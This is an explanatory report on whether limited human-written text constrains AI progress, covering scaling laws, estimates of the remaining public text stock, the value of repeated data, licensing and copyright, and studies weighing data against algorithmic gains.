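# Data availability as a limit on AI progress

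## What does it mean for data to limit AI progress?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that predicts text. It gets its abilities from examples, mostly text that people wrote for other people, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, and computer code. Developers who want a better model can buy more chips, look for better training methods, or find more and better examples. The last option is difficult because the public written record is finite and much of what skilled people know isn't in it. The phrase "data bottleneck" refers to the possibility, which some people fear and others hope for, that these limits will hold AI back.

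### How a model is made, and what it consumes

Developers build a language model in stages that use very different kinds of data. The largest companies keep most of the details private, so the clearest view comes from Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process.

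In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token at every point in an enormous body of text. A token is a whole word or a piece of one, and OpenAI's rule of thumb is that it is about three-quarters of an English word. Nobody has to label anything at this stage, because the next token in the text is the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about 25 trillion words, or 250 million books of 100,000 words each. Olmo 3 learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues then added a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, which they chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

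The later stages of training are called post-training. They begin with demonstrations, each of which pairs a question or task with a good response. Olmo 3 had about 2.3 million of these. Researchers call a demonstration a trajectory when it records the steps a person or model took to carry out the task, as well as the result. Other models wrote most of Olmo 3's demonstrations. The Olmo team collected questions from existing sets and had two stronger reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write out much of the working. For programming tasks, the team kept the answers that passed automatic tests. Training data produced by a model is called synthetic data. This approach works well when a stronger model already exists to copy from, so it doesn't help developers who are building the strongest model.

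Training Olmo 3 on further demonstrations from another capable model, Qwen 3 32B, lowered its performance. The same answers became useful again when the team paired each with a worse answer from a much smaller model and trained Olmo 3 on 200,000 such pairs to prefer the better answer.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The verifier is a program, a rubric or a person used to judge whether an attempt succeeded. For a mathematics problem, it can compare the final answer with the known one. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and had a model grade against them. RL therefore requires tasks and verifiers, but not written solutions. Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000 tasks, which had to be of the right difficulty. If every attempt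 at a task gets the same score, as happens when the model always solves it, the scores don't separate good attempts from bad ones and the model can't learn from them. Ettinger and colleagues removed such cases during training.

The stages use very different amounts of data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, used 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, a ratio of about 300 to 1. A developer who says data is short may therefore mean trillions of words of ordinary prose, or a few thousand hard problems with a reliable way to grade the answers. A shortage of problems is much easier to fix with money and effort than a shortage of prose.

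### What more text buys

For pretraining there is a formula. A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from, and the best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

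L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

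Each doubling of the data divides the data term by 2^0.28, or about 1.21, which reduces it by about 18%. The absolute reduction gets smaller each time because the term itself is shrinking, and each doubling takes twice as much new text as the one before. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The following results come from putting those figures into the formula and then doubling the data four times while keeping the model the same size.

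| Training tokens | New text since the last row | Data term, B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | – | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| 5.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 0.111 | 1.884 |
| 11.2 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 0.091 | 1.865 |
| 22.4 trillion | 11.2 trillion | 0.075 | 1.849 |

Training on 16 times as much text lowers the loss by less than 5%. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data, and each further halving takes another 12 times. Starting from the amount of data used to train Chinchilla, the first halving would take roughly 17 trillion tokens and the second 200 trillion. Further gains need exponentially more data because each equal proportional cut in the data term multiplies the text required by the same factor. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the supply of public text at some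 hundreds of trillions of tokens, and that supply can't be multiplied at will to meet the need.

The gains in the last column may matter more than they appear to, because small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens that used the same amount of computation. The formula puts their losses only about 0.06 apart, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The formula gives no way to convert a change in loss into a change in ability.

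The comparison with Gopher also helps explain why demand for text grew. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Computation is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a hundredfold larger budget calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter in practice, but many developers use far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A small model trained on many more tokens per parameter costs less to run afterwards. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on around 850 tokens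 per parameter.

The constants are not reliable to the second decimal place. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart, fitted the equation again and got a data exponent of 0.366. With that exponent, doubling the data removes about 22% of the data term, and halving the term takes less than 7 times the data instead of 12. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed, and the published exponent had also lost accuracy in rounding. The refit looks like the better guide, since it recovers the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that the published constants miss, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a similar exponent, 0.353, on a different collection of web text. The refit also makes the data term at Chinchilla's size less than half as large,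 which leaves less to gain from extra text.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the formula. In its tests, the formula did poorly at forecasting large training runs from small ones, and the errors grew with the gap in computation between them. The table above is a fair picture of diminishing returns, but not a forecast for any particular model.

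### Quantity, quality and coverage

The scaling law measures data in tokens, but the number of tokens doesn't fully describe a data shortage. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, divides data shortages into three types in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It credits the division to the researcher Herbie Bradley.

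A shortage of quantity means that a developer wants more of the kind of data it already has, such as more articles like Wikipedia's. A shortage of quality means that the data shows a skill but has too few good examples of it. For instance, the data may include plenty of solutions to hard mathematics problems but few in which an expert sets out each step correctly. A shortage of coverage means that the data doesn't show a skill at all. Forethought gives the example of building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The training data may contain thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one, with the choices and corrections made along the way.

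The division is slightly imprecise because quality has no agreed measure. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition in which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance. Even so, the division shows what the scaling law leaves out. More quantity raises D, while better quality changes the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite some evidence for the effect of quality from work by Bi and others, in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Coverage does not appear in the formula. The loss is an average over the sort of text that the developer collected, so it doesn't measure skills that nobody wrote down, and a model could approach the ideal loss of 1.69 and still be unable to build the spreadsheet.

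### Stopping, slowing and steering

People who argue about data bottlenecks often mean different things by "limit". In the strictest sense, a limit stops progress completely. With the scaling law's published constants, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens cannot reach a loss below about 1.85, however large it is. But that minimum applies to one training method and one kind of text. Developers who reach it will try to change the method or the data, and progress would stop only if nothing they tried could replace the missing data.

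A shortage can also slow progress, so that each improvement costs more or takes longer. Forethought thinks progress in 2025 was already slower than it would have been with more good internet text, though new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody can observe what would have happened with more text, and gains from other sources can hide a slowdown.

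A data shortage may also change which skills improve. Programming has abundant written examples, and test suites can easily check the work. There are few examples of judging which experiments are worth running, and few easy ways to check those judgements. If what a model learns in one area carries over only weakly to others, which Forethought considers a fair description of RL so far, progress can be very fast in programming and slow elsewhere. An average score across benchmarks would hide this difference, especially because benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are easy to mark.

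Tacit knowledge, or know-how, is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. For example, an experienced engineer may sense that a design will fail without yet being able to say why.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a dispute over how much this matters. Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, argues that AI research depends on many skills people learn by experience, and that the data to teach those skills does not exist yet. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of expert trajectories in every field in which they must be competent. Tom Davidson of Forethought emphasises sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People learn a job from a tiny fraction of the examples today's models require, so he thinks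 a better learning method is possible and that AI systems doing AI research would probably find one quickly.

On Reed's account, turning unrecorded know-how into training data should speed up AI progress, perhaps a great deal, but the slow work of recording it would limit how fast that happens. On Forethought's account, such records could matter a good deal before AI can do its own research, but AI would need far fewer of them once a more efficient way of learning exists.

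## How much human text is left to train on?

The best-known estimate of the usable stock of public human text comes from Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, who first published it in 2022 and revised it heavily in 2024. The revised figure is about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continue, the team expects developers to be training on the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. Both results come from multiplying several rough estimates together, some much rougher than others.

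### Counting the web

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. If a word appears on 1% of pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and the median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's counts are unreliable, though. Its programming interface, which the team used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words.

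An average page in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or about 1,750 tokens at roughly four bytes each. Multiplying this by the central estimate of the number of pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which draws each quantity from a range, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone accounts for about 130 trillion.

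Much of this text is of poor quality. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best model was trained on only about a tenth of the original archive. They concluded that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. At 20%, near the middle of that range, about 100 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens would remain.

The last step raises the estimate again, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues judged that this makes the stock effectively three to five times larger. Their charts show about 400 trillion tokens, while their summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

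The 300 trillion figure therefore represents closer to 100 trillion tokens of different text, used several times in training. The AI researcher Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, cites 300 trillion as the amount of useful public text in existence, which is probably about three times too high.

As a check, the team also multiplied the number of internet users by the amount each one writes. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens, which is only an upper bound because it includes text from closed platforms and private messages.

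### Reading the same text again

The allowance for repetition rests on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. They replaced the number of training tokens in the scaling law with an effective number, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would have done as much good:

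D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, or passes minus one. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the experiments put it at about 15. Each repeat is then worth roughly one-fifteenth less than the one before. For a developer with 100 trillion distinct tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh text, D′ | Average value of a repeated token |
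|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | – |
| 2 | 200 trillion | 197 trillion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 372 trillion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,048 trillion | 0.63 |
| 40 | 4,000 trillion | 1,489 trillion | 0.36 |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. In the largest direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained on 178 billion different tokens. Beyond about 16 passes, additional passes quickly become less useful, and the formula limits the value of repeating the text in this example to that of 1,600 trillion fresh tokens. The formula overestimates the value of extreme repetition, because it doesn't account for the loss rising partway through training, as it did in some runs, including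 ones with 44 passes.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) recently found that repeated text is worth less than earlier work had estimated. They used smaller models, mostly between 23 million and 361 million parameters. For each size, they also measured the results of a single pass over various amounts of fresh text, so they could measure the value of a repeat directly instead of inferring it from a fitted formula. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, in line with the earlier work, but the value then dropped faster than the older formula predicts. The average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after about five passes with 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten with 300. The older formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

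One reason for the gap is that the older formula never lets D′ fall below U, so it assumes that repetition does no harm. But Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the runs they could compare ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Larger models also tolerated less repetition when the amount of text stayed the same. On one billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed. Developers who keep building larger models on a fixed supply of public web text can therefore expect fewer useful passes over it.

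These results favour the lower end of the multiplier range that Villalobos and colleagues used. At 20 tokens per parameter, five and a half passes multiply the effective size of the stock by about 3.3 on Chai and Xiong's figures, and by 4.9 on the older formula. The lower number comes from the more careful measurement, but it may not hold for today's largest models, which are much larger than those in either set of experiments.

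### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and weighted them equally. One projection extends the past trend. Training sets for notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the largest had reached roughly 10 trillion tokens. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest to about 330 trillion, which is close to the estimated stock and explains the median date of 2028.

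The other projection starts from the computation, C, that developers are likely to have. Combining C = 6ND with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives D = √(20C/6), so a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens. The projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then grows more slowly, because the team expected limits on chips, electricity and money.

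Because demand grows exponentially, the date when text runs out is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock one-third smaller would run out about six months sooner, and a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about 16 months longer than one of 300 trillion. The date depends more on the growth rate and on how much text developers choose to use per parameter.

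Many developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run, a practice called overtraining. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The same amount of computation could have trained a model with 31 billion parameters on 3.1 trillion tokens. That is five times as many tokens per parameter but only 2.2 times as much text, because the model is smaller.

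Overtraining by a factor of five takes 2.2 times as much text, which is about one year's growth at the historical rate, so it moves the projected date from 2028 to 2027. A factor of 100 takes ten times the text and moves the date to 2025. In the team's simple model of costs and revenue, a factor as high as 100 could be the most profitable choice under some assumptions about demand. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 10 and the 8-billion version by nearly 100. Developers tend to overtrain their largest models less because the extra training costs so much, and the largest models would use up the stock of text first.

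### The forecast so far

Epoch's 2022 prediction that high-quality text would run out around the middle of 2024 was wrong. Epoch had counted only about 10 trillion tokens of such text, and by September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba was training on 18 trillion tokens. The count was low because Epoch had assumed that roughly half of the text had to come from books, scientific papers and other curated sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections did. That finding increased the estimated stock about fivefold, and the results on repetition increased it again. The 2024 estimate could also prove too low, because how much text is usable depends on the methods available at the time.

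So far the newer forecast has been more accurate, although the evidence is patchy. Epoch AI's table of training-set sizes shows rapid growth up to the spring of 2025. Meta went from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 30 trillion for Llama 4 a year later. Alibaba went from 18 trillion to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in seven months. DeepSeek used 15 trillion for V3 at the end of 2024 and 33 trillion for V4 in 2026. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion in 2024 would give 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Alibaba's 36 trillion was above the 2025 figure, but DeepSeek's 33 trillion is well below the 2026 one.

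DeepSeek's figure is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens that the estimate implies. But the companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish such figures. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but this number seems to be inferred from the computation used, and the table gives only 23 trillion for the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

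The growth of training computation provides another check on the forecast. Epoch AI put the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is a hundredth of the level at which the stock is forecast to run out. If training computation keeps growing about fivefold a year, it would reach that level nearly three years after Grok 4's release in 2025, which again points to 2028. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because developers now use part of their training computation for reinforcement learning, which needs little new text.

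It isn't clear why the disclosed figures have levelled off. One possibility is that the easily available text is running short. If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl is usable, the free archive contains between 13 trillion and 52 trillion usable tokens, and training sets of 30 to 36 trillion are within that range. Developers who want much more may have to crawl the rest of the web themselves. Another possibility is that, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies ran out of chips for larger pretraining runs just as researchers found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from the published figures.

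People in the industry disagree about how close the limit is. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Musk's claim that the supply had run out by January 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the estimates above if he meant all public text, though it may be closer to the truth for the best books and papers. Depue makes the milder claim that data is starting to limit AI more than chips do. In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI accepts that human-written text might run out by 2030 but expects synthetic data and other media to fill the gap.

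Using up the text wouldn't stop progress at once. Developers could still make models larger, which reduces the part of the loss that comes from limited size. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, before the gains level off, this could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in computation would if there were enough text. Chai and Xiong's results are less hopeful. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted curves predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five passes through the text. That takes roughly 35 times the computation of a single pass with a model sized at 20 tokens per parameter, and within the range they tested, using more computation makes the model worse. But they used only one training recipe, and one designed for repeated text might do better.

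### Permission, and other sources

The estimate counts every page in Google's index as available, but many owners don't want AI companies to use their pages. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that within a year, new robots.txt requests covered about 5% of all tokens in C4 and more than 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

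These losses are modest in quantity. If demand keeps growing at its historical rate, losing 5% of the stock brings exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% by about eight months. The damage to quality is probably greater, because news sites and other well-maintained sources are the most likely to object. The losses also depend on compliance, because a robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore.

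Copyright similarly affects some of the best text but little of the total. In June 2025, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, a US federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use and that the company could buy printed books and scan them. The ruling did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a central library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over roughly 500,000 books. At 100,000 words each, those books contain about 67 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what DeepSeek used for V4. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it left a legal route to books for companies that can afford to buy and scan them. Even ten million scanned books would add only about 1.3 trillion tokens.

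Developers can also pay for permission to use text. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google signing deals for text from Reddit and news organisations, and DeepSeek lists both licensed material and public web pages among its sources. Such deals restore access to existing text, and some also provide a steady supply of new posts and articles. New web pages are less useful than they used to be because programs now write some of them. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of its training data for V4.

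Audio and video add less than their volume suggests. A million hours of speech, at 150 words a minute, comes to only about 12 billion tokens when transcribed. Models can also learn directly from video and images, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web holds the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens of video and 300 trillion of images. They concluded that demand was growing too fast for even this much data to prevent a shortage.

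Closed social platforms and messaging services each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens. Using this text would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but it would violate the privacy of people who never expected a company to train on their messages. The text is scattered among rival companies, too, and much of it is probably low quality. The team also considered hiring people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, nearly as much as the whole stock of good, distinct web text. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

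## Has past progress come from better data or better algorithms?

Developers have also learned to get more out of the text they already have. A model built today can match an older one with a small fraction of the computation, partly because training methods have improved and partly because developers choose the training text more carefully. If most of the gains came from choosing text more carefully, they may run out even while chips keep improving, because most of the better public datasets come from filtering the same web pages, and filtering can only improve a fixed stock of text so much. The relative contribution of data and algorithms also matters for forecasts of self-improving AI, which extrapolate past software progress. Forethought defines this progress as getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data.

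### Swapping datasets and recipes

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran a direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They differ in the procedure that adjusts the parameters, in how the model represents word order, and in many smaller details. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a scrape of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

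Patel and Han used training budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest error on unseen text from the same dataset. They couldn't use that error to compare datasets because some text is easier to predict, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

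They then converted the scores into compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improved method or dataset reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. It can be read from two curves of benchmark score against training computation, one for the old dataset and one for the new. If the old dataset gives a certain score at 10^19 operations, and the smallest budget at which the new dataset gives that score is 8.3 × 10^17 operations, the multiplier is 10^19 divided by 8.3 × 10^17, or about 12.

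| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Compute multiplier over six years | Operations needed to match the 2019 baseline at 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better dataset | 1.51 | 12.0 | 8.3 × 10^17 |
| Better model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
| Both together | 1.57 | about 15 | 6.7 × 10^17 |

On these figures, the gain from better data was 3.24 times the gain from better recipes. Patel and Han also tested whether the two gains depend on each other. They trained all 49 combinations at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 operations, and modelled each score as an average plus one amount for the recipe and another for the dataset. This sum explained 88% of the variation, so a good dataset helps old and new recipes by similar amounts. They trained each combination only once, so the remaining 12% includes noise as well as any interaction.

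The multipliers don't combine as neatly as the scores. Independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 should multiply to about 44, but changing both gave only about 15. One possible reason is that very small models score close to chance on multiple-choice questions even with good data, which limits how much computation an improvement can appear to save. This shortfall makes the ratio of 3.24 less reliable. Assuming both separate multipliers start from the 2019 baseline, switching to the new dataset first saves 12x, and the new recipe then multiplies that saving by only 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it saves 3.7x and the dataset multiplies that by about 4, which is nearly an even split. Data mattered at least as much as the recipe in this experiment, but how much more depends on which change is counted first.

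### How far the result extends

At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 operations trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much computation. Even OpenWebText has enough text for a run this small, so the experiment compares the quality of datasets and provides almost no evidence about the value of having more data.

Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one can take in a lot of it and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also reduces the supply of text. By the previous section's estimates, keeping the best 10% of web text instead of the best 20% would leave about 50 trillion distinct tokens instead of 100 trillion. A training run of 400 trillion tokens would then need eight passes through the text instead of four,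 with diminishing returns from repeated passes.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. OLMES tests knowledge of ordinary English prose, and patents probably don't help much with that. A programming benchmark might well reverse the order. One reader of the post argued that Patel and Han should have used perplexity, the usual measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. But perplexity favors models whose training data resembles the test text.

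Small runs probably understate the value of better recipes as well. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was to make very large training runs possible. Some changes keep long runs stable. Others, such as FlashAttention, save time and memory without reducing the number of operations. Neither kind adds much to a compute multiplier measured on small models.

They also left out synthetic data and data written by experts, and most of their datasets are different selections from Common Crawl. Their 12x figure therefore measures the kind of gain most likely to run out. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress of the last two years.

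Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that improvements to pretraining datasets are easy to test, because a researcher can train models on different selections of text and see which performs best. AI systems could run many such tests quickly, so progress on data might speed up once they do more of the research. This is a good reason to expect filtering to improve faster, but it doesn't raise the limit on what filtering can achieve. Filters chosen by testing small models could also be too strict for large ones.

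### Algorithms that gain value with scale

Earlier work credited algorithms with far larger gains. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using a version of the scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, and about 22,000 times over the whole period.

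The measure of performance was perplexity on fixed collections of text, including Wikipedia articles. Training on a dataset full of clear explanations may greatly improve a model's exam scores but do little to help it predict Wikipedia text, so this measure probably misses much of the value of better data. But the method also credits algorithms with any improvement that doesn't come from a larger model or more tokens, including some that comes from better data.

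The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that they don't, and that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this objection could be devastating.

To trace where the gains had come from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

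Comparisons of designs at different budgets showed larger gains. The avoidable error of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, fell with computation, C, roughly as C^−0.093, while the LSTM's fell as C^−0.067. Because the Transformer improves faster, its compute multiplier nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. Extrapolating these trends to 2023 budgets gives a 352x gain from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found contributes a further factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360x.

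Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue for years without new inventions, because old ones yield larger gains as developers spend more on training. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computation to develop and test.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that they extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more likely to be right than the exact figure of 352x.

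| Work | Period | What differed between models | Measure of performance | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Anything, in published models | Prediction of fixed texts | About 2.8 a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Design and training method | Prediction of web text | 3,360 in total, by extrapolation |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Model recipe and dataset | Ten easy benchmarks | About 15 in total |

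These results are compatible because the experiments cover different changes. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, and they looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens for every recipe, so their comparison leaves out both large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so they couldn't measure the value of a better one. The 6.5-fold gap between their total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000x can't be read as the contribution of data, because errors in the exponents alone could account for it.

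They do cite one comparison of datasets that used more computation, from 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, but the researchers who ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. That suggests careful filtering can still help with up to a thousand times the computation that Patel and Han used. But training Grok 4 took 50,000 times as much computation as the largest run in that comparison.

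### Data made for the purpose

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for a large share of the progress people usually credit to algorithms. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same design and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 had more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resembled the benchmarks. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell.

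The comparison makes it hard to believe that design explains the difference, but it doesn't separate better data from more data. Millidge admitted that his evidence was "theoretically just vibes" and proposed training old and new recipes on old and new datasets, which is close to what Patel and Han did a year later. Their results support him on filtered web text, but they didn't test the synthetic and expert data that he considers so important.

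Some of these gains may be narrower than they look. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, a subject no benchmark covers. He doesn't think that loss matters, and for most users he is probably right. But it would mean that some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from improving the skills that people test at the expense of others.

Ho thinks data and scale have both played an important part. His best guess is that software of all kinds, including post-training, now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At that rate, the almost six years from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 would have brought about a millionfold gain, far more than the differences in design seem able to explain. Models also improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.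 But some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

There may be no correct way to divide credit for the most recent gains between data and algorithms, because neither would have worked alone. Reinforcement learning was a new training method, but it needed suitable tasks and verifiers, which would have been of little use without it.

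### What fast followers copy

Patel also cites how quickly weaker developers catch up as evidence that data matters. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that rivals can copy data by sending questions to a company's model and training on the answers, a practice called distillation, but can't copy training tricks that way. If the tricks were driving progress, he reasons, catching up should be harder than it is.

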